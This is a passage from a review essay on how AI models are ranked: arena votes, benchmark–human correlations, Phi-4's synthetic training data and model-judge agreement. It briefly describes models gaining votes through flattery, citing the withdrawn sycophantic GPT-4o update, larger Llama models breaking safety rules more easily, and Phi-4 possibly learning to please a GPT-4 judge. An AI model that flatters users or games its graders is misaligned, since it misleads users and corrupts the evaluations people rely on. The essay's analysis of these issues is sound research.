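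The Bradley–Terry figure is even harder to interpret. If a user has seen a model once and preferred it, that model has won all its votes, and a program without a correction will raise its rating without limit, past that of a model that won nine votes out of ten. Elo starts every model at the same rating and, in this study, moved it by at most 32 points per vote, so a model with one win stays near the middle. Gârbacea and colleagues suggest instead that Elo smooths individual tastes towards the overall ranking. But each person's Elo ratings started out equal and used only that person's votes, so they contained no information about the overall ranking. If the Elo ratings show moderate agreement, it must therefore come from the votes themselves, and the Bradley–Terry figure of 0.04 reflects the method more than the users.

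One check would be to split each person's votes in half and see whether the halves agree with each other better than with the overall ranking. Another would be to simulate users who all share the same tastes and vote on the same pairs. Neither check appears in the paper's main text. The paper does show that a person's topics and writing style help predict their ratings, with 35% less error for Elo than guessing the average. However, the researchers tested the predictor on the same 18 people they used to choose its design, which tends to make it look more accurate than it is.

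Arena's data may never settle the question because it includes so few votes per user. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) points out that in January 2024 Arena had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, fewer than three each on average. The paper argues for asking the same person to compare the same models on the same kind of task several times. A single vote shows only which model the person preferred, while repeated votes also show how strongly they preferred it.

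Pooling similar people is a more practical way to reduce the noise. For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited 23,404 people in the US and UK through their employer, the research-recruitment company Prolific. Each participant chose a topic, talked with two unnamed models for at least three turns and then compared them. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places out of 28, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Some of this difference is noise, but the groups were of similar size, so noise alone probably doesn't explain why the gap was about twice as large for age. One Mistral model ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and tenth among Britons aged 55 and over.

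### Rankings by language and task

In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) studied about 89,000 Arena comparisons of 52 models in 116 languages. They found that 72% of the votes with a clear winner cancelled out, meaning that a vote for model A over model B had a matching vote for B over A.

That figure sounds worse than it is. If A beats B in 64 of 100 votes, B's 36 wins cancel 36 of A's, so 72% of the votes cancel. A split like this can easily happen when two models are close in quality, and Arena deliberately pairs models of similar rank.

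The better evidence comes from fitting a separate ranking to each language or language family. These rankings showed much wider gaps between models than the global one, and they put the models in a different order. The global top five shifted by 5 to 14 places on average across language families. Grok-4, one of the five, came last among voters using Afro-Asiatic languages, the family that includes Arabic and Hebrew. But the researchers tested each ranking on the same votes they had used to fit it, and some groups had as few as 50 votes for 52 models. With so few votes, this exaggerates the gaps. Random groups of votes gave much narrower gaps, so the small number of votes probably doesn't fully explain the result. Testing the rankings on new votes in each language would be fairer.

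Task seems to affect votes less than language does. Rankings by task alone predicted votes barely better than the global ranking did. Jung and colleagues found that the order of models within most topics resembled the overall order, with some exceptions. For example, none of the eight Claude models in their data made the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing and analysis.

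### Do people prefer answers that flatter them?

Voters may also reward a model for agreeing with them or praising them. Arena had a model label the tone of answers and found that very positive ones beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Adjusting for tone and emojis lowered the experimental Maverick's rank and raised Claude 3.7's. But a cheerful answer isn't necessarily flattering, and a model may sound more cheerful when it has a good answer. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some users had asked the model to make fun of them.

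Petrova and colleagues summarise a 2024 study by Li and others, who found that people were less sensitive to errors and favoured answers that shared their own stance, whereas advanced models put more weight on correctness. They also cite a 2024 study by Hosking and colleagues, in which an assertive tone biased people's ratings, which also gave too little weight to factual mistakes. In *Style Over Substance* (2025), answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes.

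None of these studies isolates flattery. A direct test would show people the same answer with and without praise, then ask them to choose again after they had acted on it. The studies are still good reason not to treat a preference as proof of quality. Someone who asks whether their business plan is sound may well vote for a favorable answer, even if the plan is poor. Training on such votes would make a model give favorable answers more often. OpenAI's withdrawal of an overly flattering GPT-4o update in 2025 showed that this risk is practical.

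### What votes are good for

Votes are still the most direct large-scale evidence of which answer people like on first reading, and they are reliable enough to separate strong models from weak ones. In Jung and colleagues' data, even the topic ranking that differed most from the overall ranking correlated with it at 0.60. Small gaps in score deserve much less weight. According to Moondra and colleagues, only 50 points separated the top 50 models on Arena's site in May 2026, which means the first would win about 57 votes in 100 against the fiftieth.

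Users also keep asking new questions, which makes an arena harder to train for than a fixed benchmark. Developers can still train for an arena, since 7.3% of the prompts Cohere received from Arena in December 2024 reappeared word for word in January.

A company choosing a model can learn more from the votes than from the leaderboard if it counts only votes on requests like its own. Jung and colleagues built a tool that lets people select topics, weight them and see how the ranking changes. A company with enough users can also collect votes inside its own product, as Scale AI does. These voters are in the middle of a real task, and the company can check later whether the answer they chose worked.

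## Whether benchmark scores rank models as people do

Votes are an imperfect measure, but researchers can use them to test benchmarks. They rank a set of models by benchmark score and again by people's preferences, then compare the two rankings. They usually use Spearman's rank correlation, which ranges from −1 for reversed orders to 1 for identical ones. Published correlations range from below 0 to above 0.95, and much of the variation comes from which models the researchers compared.

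### Four sizes of one model

Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues (2025), in *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models*, studied Meta's four Llama 2 chat models, which range from 7 to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They ran the models on 160 benchmarks and paid 2,104 people to compare the models' answers with those of OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The comparisons covered 11,291 single requests, such as how to make minestrone, and 2,081 longer conversations. At least three people judged each comparison on a seven-point scale from strongly preferring Llama to strongly preferring GPT-3.5.

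Most benchmarks correlated strongly with people's ratings. The correlation was among the strongest for ARC, a set of school science questions, and HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage. But the Llama models with higher benchmark scores tended to do worse against GPT-3.5 on safety prompts and on prompts designed to draw out dishonest or harmful answers. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that more capable models may break the rules in these areas more easily. The raters only said which answer they preferred, however, so they may also have marked models down for refusing. Ratings on language help, such as making a sentence friendlier, and on open questions did not correlate with most benchmarks.

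Each of these correlations is based on only four points, one per model, so it has to exceed 0.95 to pass the usual test of statistical significance. Four models can be ranked in only 24 orders, so a benchmark unrelated to users' preferences would match the human order by chance one time in 24. Among 160 such benchmarks, about seven would match it perfectly.

A bigger problem is that the four models differ mainly in size. Larger models do better at most things, and any two measures that improve with size will correlate. The study therefore can't show whether a benchmark would identify the better of two models that are the same size or come from different companies.

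The same limit affects the study's other results. Schaeffer and colleagues used three of the models to fit a formula that predicts human ratings from benchmark scores, then tested it on the fourth. The predictions were mostly close. But a formula that captures only the rise in ratings with model size will often be about right for the fourth model, whatever the benchmarks measure. They also found that three dimensions account for all the correlations between benchmarks and ratings. Four models cannot produce more than three dimensions, so this result doesn't show how many abilities the benchmarks measure.

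The study shows that, within this family, increasing model size improved both benchmark scores and most human ratings. The exceptions are worth following up because, if size were the only factor, all the scores and ratings would have risen together.

### Ten models of one size

In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ruled out model size as an explanation by giving ten AI agents the same 30-billion-parameter base model to train into an assistant. Each agent chose its own data and methods. The researchers scored the ten assistants on 20 benchmarks and collected blind preference votes at a research conference and online, 795 of which went into the ratings. For each of 12 capability tests, they measured how far an assistant's score had moved from the base model's score towards that of NVIDIA's own assistant, which has the same base. They used the median of these measurements to summarise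 each assistant's benchmark results.

This summary had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the human ratings. With only ten models, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9. Individual benchmarks varied a great deal:

| Measure | What it covers | Rank correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| WildBench | Answers to real users' requests, scored by a model judge | 0.95 |
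| Arena-Hard | Answers to difficult chat prompts, scored by a model judge | 0.85 |
| SciCode | Code for scientific problems | 0.82 |
| Answer length | Median length of the assistant's answers to voters | 0.78 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 0.77 |
| AIME 2026 | Competition mathematics | 0.10 |
| HMMT February 2026 | Competition mathematics | −0.30 |

Any value between −0.65 and 0.65 could easily be chance, so the results for the two mathematics contests mean only that the study found no relationship. WildBench's 0.95 is the best of 20 results and is probably partly due to luck.

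The assistant with the highest AIME score got 66.7% of the problems right, against 21.7% for NVIDIA's assistant, but came eighth of the ten in the voting. Its agent had trained it on long chains of reasoning. In 8.6% of its answers to voters, the reasoning used up the length limit and the site had to ask again for a final answer. Some benchmark failures would hardly matter to a user. GPQA required a last line in the form "Answer: X", and one assistant left this out of 95% of its answers and scored 2.3%.

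Answer length predicted the human ratings about as well as the 12 benchmarks did. The chat benchmarks may therefore match voters partly because model judges and people both rate long answers higher. But length can't fully explain why the benchmarks in general match human ratings, because the 12-benchmark summary still correlated at 0.72 with the ratings after the researchers adjusted them for length and formatting.

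In a second stage, each agent received the votes on its own assistant and had three more days to improve it. This comes closer to testing whether raising a benchmark score also helps users, which is what developers care about. Eight of the ten assistants gained on NVIDIA's in the human ratings, while benchmark scores barely moved. The changes in the two measures had a correlation of −0.19. This is weak evidence against a link, because with only ten models the true correlation could be as high as 0.5, and small changes in benchmark scores are mostly noise. But it does show that developers can improve human ratings with very little progress on benchmarks. The median answer of the assistant that gained most grew from 61 tokens to 508.

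### Why a high correlation says little about the leaders

Suppose people rank 20 models, and a benchmark puts them in the same order except that it reverses the top five. The rank correlation is still 0.97. A company that chose the benchmark's top model would get the one people ranked fifth.

Ordinary errors have a similar effect without any reversal. Suppose a benchmark predicts each model's arena rating with a typical error of 30 points. If *s* is the spread of the models' true ratings and *e* is the spread of the errors, both measured as standard deviations, the correlation between predicted and true ratings is

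$$r = \frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2 + e^2}}$$

Across a wide range of models, with a spread of 100 points, the correlation is 0.96. Among a few leading models with a spread of 15 points, it is only 0.45, although the benchmark is equally accurate in both cases. Statisticians call this effect restriction of range. The benchmark will almost never misorder two models that are 150 points apart, but it will misorder two that are 15 points apart about 36% of the time.

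Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found the effect in practice in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*. They ranked 18 models by using a model to judge their answers to a fixed set of prompts, then compared the results with Chatbot Arena's ratings from July 2024. The best combinations of judge, prompts and scoring method reached a correlation of about 0.96. The researchers then looked only at pairs of models with similar Arena ratings, excluding pairs too close for the voters to separate.

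Agreement, measured with Kendall's tau, fell sharply for almost every combination. Tau depends on how many pairs of models two rankings put in the same order. With GPT-4o as the judge and prompts from the AlpacaEval benchmark, tau fell by 25 points for models about 40 rating points apart, which means about 12 more pairs in every 100 were in the wrong order. A 40-point rating lead corresponds to winning 56 votes in 100, and most of the leading models on Arena's site are now closer together than that.

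A correlation of 0.96 is good evidence that an automated ranking can separate strong models from weak ones, but not that it can correctly order two versions of the same model.

The choice of prompts also affects how well a judge's results match people's votes on Arena. Gao and colleagues tested 12 judges, and all of them matched Arena better with prompts from Arena-Hard than with prompts from AlpacaEval. With Qwen-2.5-72B as the judge, the correlation across the same 18 models was below 0.5 on AlpacaEval and 0.84 on Arena-Hard. Arena-Hard's prompts come from Arena's users, so this result is consistent with the idea that a test predicts preferences best when its tasks resemble the voters' requests.

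The language of a benchmark also affects how closely its scores match people's rankings. *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) compared models for Basque on benchmarks and in a human arena. Average scores on Basque benchmarks correlated above 0.80 with the arena rankings, and the match was especially close for tests written in Basque by people rather than translated from English. For English benchmarks the correlation was positive but too weak to be statistically significant, and for Spanish ones there was none on average. Some English and Spanish tests had strongly negative correlations, because the models that improved most in Basque had lost ability in the other languages.

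### When automated measures agree with each other

Judge-based rankings might match voters' rankings only because judges and voters like the same good-looking answers. In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt (2026) tested whether such rankings also reflect correctness. They used five benchmarks with known answers and removed the options from the multiple-choice questions, so models had to write out their answers. A model judge, gpt-oss-20b, saw two answers at a time without the answer key and picked the one it judged more likely to be correct. Remeli and Hardt turned these choices into Bradley–Terry ratings and compared them with the models' accuracy.

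The two rankings had a correlation above 0.9 on four of the five benchmarks, with only 6–9% of model pairs in the wrong order. On the fifth, a factual quiz called SimpleQA, about a fifth of pairs were in the wrong order, which is still surprisingly good given that the judge could answer only 4.9% of the questions itself. When the same judge marked single answers as right or wrong instead of comparing answers, 38% of pairs were in the wrong order. Comparing also worked better than marking for two of the three other weak judges tested on SimpleQA.

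A judge that doesn't know the answer can still pick up signs of a weak model. Models that keep writing after their final answer and repeat themselves tend to be less accurate. To test whether this repetition influences the judge, Remeli and Hardt took pairs of answers without it and added it to one answer in each pair. That answer's chance of winning fell from 65% to 29%. But where one answer was right and the other wrong, the added repetition made no clear difference. Repetition therefore works mostly as a tie-breaker, and ties are common, since both answers were right or both were wrong in nearly 58% of the comparisons.

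These results show that pairwise rankings do not reward only style, at least for questions with a correct answer. They do not show that the rankings match users' preferences, because the researchers compared the rankings with accuracy, told the judge to look for correctness, and included no users. The models were also easier to rank because their accuracy on SimpleQA ranged widely, from 4.4% to 53.8%, and the researchers had left out models within one percentage point of another. This filter does not explain the result, since adding the omitted models back on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, only lowered Kendall's tau from 0.85 to 0.82.

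Benchmarks also agree with one another. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared 17 of them and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. Agreement was only a little higher within a category such as mathematics or coding (0.79) than between categories (0.68), which suggests that a general ability underlies many of the scores. These correlations don't show whether users' preferences follow the same ability.

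That conclusion has two problems. One again concerns the range of models compared, which this time favours the benchmarks. Epoch AI points out that ability closely follows a model's release date and the computing power used in training. Some benchmarks in its collection cover models from 2019 to 2025. Almost any test will rank a 2019 model below a 2025 one, and so would users, but we can infer very little from that agreement about how users would rank this year's models.

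The other problem is that correlation does not carry over from one pair of measures to the next. Suppose benchmarks A and B have a correlation of 0.73, and B has a correlation of 0.73 with users' preferences. The correlation between A and users' preferences can then be as low as

$$0.73^2 - (1 - 0.73^2) \approx 0.07$$

A benchmark can therefore agree well with other benchmarks, including one that predicts users' preferences, and still be almost useless for predicting those preferences. The only way to find out is to compare its scores with users' preferences directly.

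*From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) used statistical analysis to reduce many benchmark tasks to eight skills. For 13 models, a simple average of the task scores correlated at about 0.86 with Chatbot Arena ratings, but a narrow subset of the tasks produced most of the agreement. Giving those tasks more weight could improve the match with Arena, but it wouldn't necessarily help a company whose users need the other skills, because models with similar Arena ratings had considerably different strengths.

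### One try and every try

Most benchmarks report how often a model succeeds on a single try, and a voter normally sees one answer from each model. Someone who uses a model every day also learns whether it succeeds consistently. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this consistency with 544 simple prompts, grouped into 136 families of four. The prompts in a family need the same skill but differ in details such as names or layout. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them.

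The Google researchers had each of 18 models answer every prompt six times. The ordinary score is the share of answers that were correct. The stricter score is the chance that a model answers a whole family of prompts correctly on all 16 tries, four for each prompt. The best five models scored 96% to 98% on the ordinary score and averaged 86% on the stricter one. GPT-6.2 Astra led Claude Opus 5.5 by 6.6 percentage points on the ordinary score (97.8% to 91.2%) and by 29.4 points on the stricter one (92.4% to 63.0%).

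Some widening is inevitable because one error in 16 tries fails the whole family. If Astra's errors were random, it would get all 16 answers right only about 70% of the time. It did much better because its errors were concentrated on a few prompts that it nearly always got wrong. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model failed every time, and the rest came from prompts that it sometimes got right.

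The stricter score puts the models in almost the same order as the ordinary one, so the two would look nearly interchangeable in a study of ranking agreement, even though they show very different gaps between models. Users may notice the larger difference because they make many requests. Suppose someone sends 20 of these prompts a day and errors fall at random. They would get at least one wrong answer on about 36% of days with a model that is right 97.8% of the time, and on about 84% of days with one that is right 91.2% of the time. In a single blind comparison, both models would answer the same prompt correctly about nine times in ten, and the voter would have to choose on some other basis.

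Kelly and colleagues argue that inconsistency also confuses and frustrates people, because they can't infer from success on one request whether to trust the model with a very similar one. This is plausible, but the researchers didn't test it on users. Their prompts also aren't typical of everyday requests. They kept only prompts that at least one model had failed during development, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images, so someone who works only with text would see fewer errors. People working with pen and paper, who attempted one prompt per family, got 90.8% of the answers right.

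Users also have to spot an error before it can affect their opinion of a model. Someone who asks a model to count the mugs in a picture may never check the count. A better test would have people use two models for several weeks and then ask which they would keep. The models would be equally accurate on a single try, but one would be more consistent.

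## Models trained on synthetic data: benchmark results against human preference

Synthetic data is training text that a model wrote. Developers who generate it control what it contains, so it can include many worked solutions to exam problems and very little everyday conversation. Microsoft's Phi models, the best-known models trained this way, have a reputation for doing much better on tests than in use. That reputation has some basis but overstates the gap, and there is little direct evidence that synthetic data itself causes it.

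### How Microsoft made Phi-4's training data

The Phi series began in 2023 with *Textbooks Are All You Need*. According to *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Aneja and colleagues, 2024), the earlier Phi models mostly reproduced the abilities of a larger model, GPT-4. Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, was an attempt to go further. Synthetic text made up 40% of its initial training mixture, and model-written versions of web pages made up another 15%. The rest was ordinary web text (15%), code (20%, some of it also synthetic), and sources such as books and academic papers (10%).

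The team started from "seeds", passages from web pages, books and code that had educational value and involved some reasoning. A model turned these into exercises, discussions and reasoning tasks, then criticised and revised its own drafts. For programming, the team gave a model existing code and had it write an instruction that the code would satisfy. They kept the instruction and code only if code regenerated from the instruction closely matched the original.

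The team also collected questions from websites and had a model answer each one several times. They dropped a question if all the answers agreed, because it was too easy, or if the answers were entirely inconsistent, because it was too hard or ambiguous. For the rest, they treated the most common answer as correct.

Abdin and colleagues argue that synthetic text is easier to learn from than human writing. A person's solution to a maths problem might open with the final answer, which a model can't predict before it has worked through the problem. A synthetic solution gives the steps in order.

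After this initial training, the team trained Phi-4 in two rounds on pairs of better and worse responses. The first round used single words that could determine whether a solution succeeded. In one example, writing "negative" at a certain point raised the chance of a correct answer from 42% to 93%. In the second round, GPT-4o scored about 850,000 pairs of full answers for accuracy, style and detail, and Phi-4 learned to favour the higher-scoring answer in each pair.

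### Phi-4's scores and its arena ratings

The table compares Phi-4 with its same-size predecessor and three other models. The benchmark scores are from Abdin and colleagues. The ratings are from LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025) and cover only multi-turn conversations, as of 16 October 2025. The ranks are from Arena (2026) and cover all conversations, as of 22 November 2026, when the site listed 427 models.

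| Measure | Phi-4 | Phi-3 Medium | GPT-4o mini | Qwen2.5-72B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 56.1 | 31.2 | 40.9 | 49.0 | 49.1 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 80.4 | 44.6 | 73.0 | 80.0 | 66.3 |
| Arena-Hard (difficult chat prompts, model judge) | 75.4 | 45.8 | 76.2 | 78.4 | 65.5 |
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 63.0 | 57.9 | 80.0 | 85.0 | 89.3 |
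| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 3.0 | 7.6 | 9.9 | 10.2 | 20.9 |
| Arena rating, longer conversations | 1239 | 1139 | 1306 | 1295 | 1316 |
| Arena rank, all conversations | 331 | 359 | 277 | 296 | 274 |

Phi-4 looks like the best of the five models on GPQA and MATH, but voters ranked it fourth. The October ratings imply it would win about 40 votes in 100 against GPT-4o mini, 42 against Qwen2.5-72B and 39 against Llama 3.3 70B. This is a real disadvantage, though many users would still prefer Phi-4's answer on a given request. Its rank of 331 looks worse partly because most of the models above it are newer.

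The other benchmarks make the votes less surprising. Phi-4 trailed GPT-4o mini on 8 of the 13 benchmarks in Microsoft's own report, including an internal one that the team wrote to guide Phi-4's development. IFEval ranks the five models in the same order as the October ratings, except that GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5-72B are swapped. Five models are too few to establish that IFEval predicts votes in general. Still, much of the apparent mismatch between Phi-4's benchmark scores and its votes comes from quoting only its best scores.

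Arena-Hard results are harder to reconcile with the votes. Phi-4 beat Llama 3.3 70B by about 10 points on Arena-Hard, yet voters on Arena, the source of the benchmark's prompts, preferred Llama. A likely reason is Phi-4's second round of preference training, which raised its Arena-Hard score from 66.5 to 75.4 but barely changed its MATH and IFEval scores. Abdin and colleagues note that training on GPT-4o's verdicts was particularly useful for Arena-Hard, which uses a GPT-4 judge. Phi-4 may have learned to produce answers that GPT-4 models rate highly more than answers that users prefer. User votes on Phi-4 with and without the second round would test this, but the report doesn't include any.

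### Explanations for Phi-4's weaker showing with voters

Leaked test questions are unlikely to explain Phi-4's strength in mathematics. Microsoft tested the model on the November 2024 AMC contests for American school pupils, which took place after the company had finished collecting the training data. Phi-4 outscored models of similar size and some much larger ones. Abdin and colleagues acknowledge that their filters could still have missed reworded questions from other benchmarks.

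**Training data that resembles exam questions** fits the evidence better. The AMC result rules out memorised answers, but the contest is still an exam, and Phi-4 was trained on many exam-style problems. More than half of the roughly 250,000 pairs in the first round of preference training came from multiple-choice questions, and nearly a third from mathematics. Abdin and colleagues partly attribute Phi-4's trouble with strict tables, bullet structures and other precise instructions to this focus. They also warn that Phi-4 sometimes gives long, elaborate answers to simple problems because its data contains so much step-by-step reasoning. A user who wants a quick answer may find that tedious.

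**Narrow coverage of everyday requests** is a related explanation. Phi-4 beat GPT-4o mini on MATH, which is in English, but trailed it 80.6 to 86.5 on MGSM, a set of easier maths problems in several languages. Arena's voters often write in languages other than English, so Phi-4 could lose many votes if it is weaker in those languages. The ratings in the table aren't broken down by language, so they can't show how many.

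Microsoft's experiments isolate the effect of synthetic data only for coverage of facts. In trials with smaller models and shorter training, the team kept a quarter of the training text the same and varied the rest. When the rest was all synthetic, models scored 4.7 points higher on MATH but 9.9 points lower on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, than when it was a mixture of synthetic and ordinary web text. The all-synthetic version also averaged slightly higher across benchmarks than the mixture Microsoft finally chose, but the team included more web text because they wanted Phi-4 to know more facts.

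Including rewritten web pages in synthetic training data can reduce the loss of knowledge. A 13-billion-parameter model trained on synthetic data without any direct rewrites of web pages scored 14.8 points below Phi-3 Medium on TriviaQA. When rewrites made up half the data, the deficit shrank to 7.7 points. This suggests that the content of synthetic text matters, as well as the fact that a model wrote it. These results are all benchmark scores, so they don't show how users would have rated the models.

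Small size limits how many facts a model can store, and Abdin and colleagues say this is why Phi-4 tends to invent biographies when asked about unknown people. But small models can still win users' votes. Google's Gemma 2 9B is smaller and older than Phi-4, and its October rating of 1249 was within the margin of error of Phi-4's. Gemma 3 4B, released a few months after Phi-4, has less than a third as many parameters and was rated 1271.

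Size doesn't fully explain the SimpleQA score either, since Phi-3 Medium is just as small and scored higher. Microsoft trained Phi-4 to decline questions it couldn't answer, so it lost the points it would have gained from lucky guesses. The model scored higher before this training. Abdin and colleagues consider the final behaviour better for users, which is plausible because a wrong answer can mislead someone, whereas a user who is told the model doesn't know can look elsewhere. Phi-4's worst score may therefore be partly the result of training that made the model better for users.

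**Weak conversational training** is another possibility, since Microsoft tuned Phi-4 mainly for single questions. If this were the main problem, Phi-4 should score noticeably worse in longer conversations than it does overall. But it placed near Gemma 2 9B and Claude 3 Haiku in both. It was within 10 points of them in the October ratings for longer conversations, and seven and three places below them, respectively, in the 2026 ranking of all conversations. The two lists are a year apart, so this is only a rough check. Most Arena conversations are also too short for a weakness in later turns to affect the overall ranking much.

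### Do OpenAI's gpt-oss models show the same pattern?

OpenAI's gpt-oss models are a possible second case. OpenAI released them for download in August 2025 in two sizes, 120b and 20b. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, quoted by Willison (2025), placed the larger one above OpenAI's o3-mini but below o4-mini, o3, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 235B. Arena's November 2026 ranking puts gpt-oss-120b in the same position relative to all five, although o3-mini ranks above it when set to reason for longer. The larger model's benchmark and Arena rankings therefore show little sign of a mismatch.

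The smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, looks more like Phi-4. In OpenAI's published results, it solved 60.7% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, compared with 49.3% for o3-mini. It also did better on competitive programming when neither model could use tools. But it ranked 278th on Arena, behind o3-mini at 231st and GPT-4o mini, a much older model, at 277th. In longer conversations it scored 50 points below o3-mini, so o3-mini would win about 57 in 100 votes between them.

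Here too, the comparison depends on the benchmark, because o3-mini was slightly ahead on a test of using software tools to handle retail customers' requests. The comparison is also very weak evidence about synthetic data. OpenAI has not published how much of gpt-oss's training text was synthetic, so a gap between the model's coding scores and users' votes for it could equally come from an emphasis on code and reasoning.

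There is even less evidence on newer releases. GPT-6.2 Astra clearly beat Claude Opus 5.5 on the simple prompts that Kelly and colleagues used to test consistency. In November 2026, however, Opus 5.5 ranked fifth on Arena and no OpenAI model was in the top 15. Astra may have been too new to have an Arena rating, and the share of its training data that was synthetic is also unknown.

### What a fixed budget buys

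Companies change many things between models besides the source of the training text, and a controlled experiment can keep more of them constant. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) trained each of three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on preference pairs, spending the same budget on either human or synthetic data. The two tasks were giving helpful answers and summarising Reddit posts.

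An 8-billion-parameter model made the synthetic pairs by writing requests in the voice of a randomly chosen persona and producing two responses to each. A larger model, Qwen-3-32B, compared the two responses 32 times, and the majority decided which was better. Each helpfulness pair cost about one cent, while the researchers estimated that a human-labelled pair would cost $1.30. So $100 bought 76 human-labelled pairs or about 9,800 synthetic ones.

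Synthetic data was much more effective than human data at low budgets. Models trained on it made most of their improvement within the first few hundred dollars, when the human-trained models had barely improved. Beyond that, more synthetic data helped little and sometimes made models worse. One model, Olmo-3-7B, won 87.6% of its helpfulness comparisons at its best budget but only 79.4% after training on $1,000 of synthetic data, when it also stopped mid-sentence more often. Banerjee and colleagues suspect that extra examples added little new information because they all came from the same small generator and the same judge. They didn't test whether a stronger generator would allow further improvement.

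The models kept improving with more human data. With $13,000 of the best human helpfulness data, two of the three models surpassed the best results from synthetic data. That budget bought 10,000 pairs, and $100 buys about as many synthetic pairs. For those two models, human data was therefore better pair for pair, and the advantage of synthetic data was its price. In summarisation, human data never matched synthetic data. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, reached a win rate of 59% with human data and 72% with synthetic data.

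The quality of human data also varied widely. Training on pairs based on the scores of Reddit comments made all three models less helpful. A funny or early comment can get a high score without being useful. Mixtures of human and synthetic data generally did worse than the better of the two sources alone.

The wins in this study come from a model judge, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which compared each answer with a reference answer from an existing dataset. Two of the researchers checked 50 comparisons per task. On helpfulness, the judge's verdicts matched one researcher's 72% of the time and the other's 76%, while the two researchers agreed with each other 80% of the time. On summaries, the judge's verdicts matched theirs 78% and 66% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other only 60% of the time. The judge is therefore a reasonable substitute for these two people, but 50 comparisons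 leave a wide margin of error, and neither researcher was a user with a request of their own.

The result may also favour synthetic data, because models trained on synthetic pairs learned one AI model's preferences and another AI model then graded them. If the two models have preferences in common that people don't share, the win rates overstate what users would notice. Longer answers don't explain the wins. On helpfulness, models trained on synthetic data wrote 82 tokens on average, compared with 288 for those trained on the best human data. The study is therefore good evidence that synthetic data is a cheap way to get high ratings from an AI grader, but weaker evidence that it satisfies users.

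### The reverse mismatch: popular answers without better scores

Synthetic data can also make a model more popular without making it much more capable. After ChatGPT's release, many developers trained small open models on its answers, hoping to copy its abilities cheaply. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested whether this worked in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output, then evaluated them with crowd workers and standard benchmarks.

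The crowd workers rated the imitation models' answers as competitive with ChatGPT's. On benchmarks, however, the imitation models closed little or none of the gap between the original small models and ChatGPT, except on tasks that the copied answers covered well. They had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style but not its knowledge, and the raters often missed their factual errors. Starting from a stronger base model helped more than training on more copied answers.

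This is the opposite of what happened with Phi-4's science and maths scores, though both models learned from text that other models had written. The difference is probably that Phi-4's exercises and solutions improved the skills that exams test, while ChatGPT's answers to ordinary requests taught a manner that people like. Lambert similarly describes learning from preferences as mostly shaping a model's style and adding less to its abilities. The benchmarks in the imitation study correctly showed little progress in knowledge, which a developer who relied on the raters alone would have missed.

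### Synthetic data in stronger models

The Phi series suggests that training on more synthetic data doesn't inevitably make a model do badly in user votes. Microsoft gave synthetic text a larger role in Phi-4 than in earlier generations, and Phi-4's October rating was 100 points above Phi-3 Medium's, enough to win about 64 of 100 votes between the two. Microsoft also changed much else, so the extra synthetic data may not have caused the improvement, but it clearly didn't prevent it.

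Developers of much stronger models use synthetic data too. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (Schaffelder and Gatt, 2025) reports that it is now used in both the initial and later training of very capable models, and cites DeepSeek's work as an example. DeepSeek-R1 had an October rating of 1405, which implies about 72 wins in 100 votes against Phi-4. Voters will therefore favour a model whose developer relied on synthetic data, but DeepSeek-R1 is also far larger than Phi-4, so its rating can't show how much that data contributed.

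The variety of the data may matter more than whether people or models wrote it. Schaffelder and Gatt had models answer questions that people had already answered. The models' answers were about three times as long and used a narrower range of words. The researchers then trained Llama models on answers from people, from Llama models alone or from several models. The Llama models trained on several models' answers predicted human-written text better and wrote less uniformly than those trained on Llama's answers alone. The researchers didn't ask users which version they preferred, and a wider vocabulary doesn't necessarily make an answer more useful.

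## How often automated graders agree with users and experts

Some of the evidence on synthetic data comes from model judges, so its reliability depends on how often those judges agree with people. In the best-known estimate, from 2023, Zheng and colleagues reported that GPT-4 agreed with people over 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. Later results range from over 95% agreement to no better than guessing, partly because researchers asked for different kinds of judgment and counted agreement differently.

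### What "over 80%" counted

Zheng and colleagues compared GPT-4's verdicts with those of 58 people, mostly graduate students, on pairs of answers from AI models. Six models, from the base model LLaMA-13B to GPT-4, answered the 80 two-part questions in MT-Bench, which cover subjects such as writing, maths and coding. GPT-4 judged each pair in both orders, and a verdict that changed with the order counted as a tie. The researchers defined agreement as the probability that GPT-4 and a randomly chosen person gave the same verdict on a randomly chosen question.

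On the first part of the questions, GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time, and people agreed with each other 81% of the time. These figures exclude every comparison in which either side called a tie, which was 36% of the comparisons between GPT-4 and people. With ties included, agreement drops to 66% and 63%, while random verdicts would agree a third of the time. GPT-4 still agrees with a person about as often as another person would, but a single verdict from it differs from a given person's about a third of the time.

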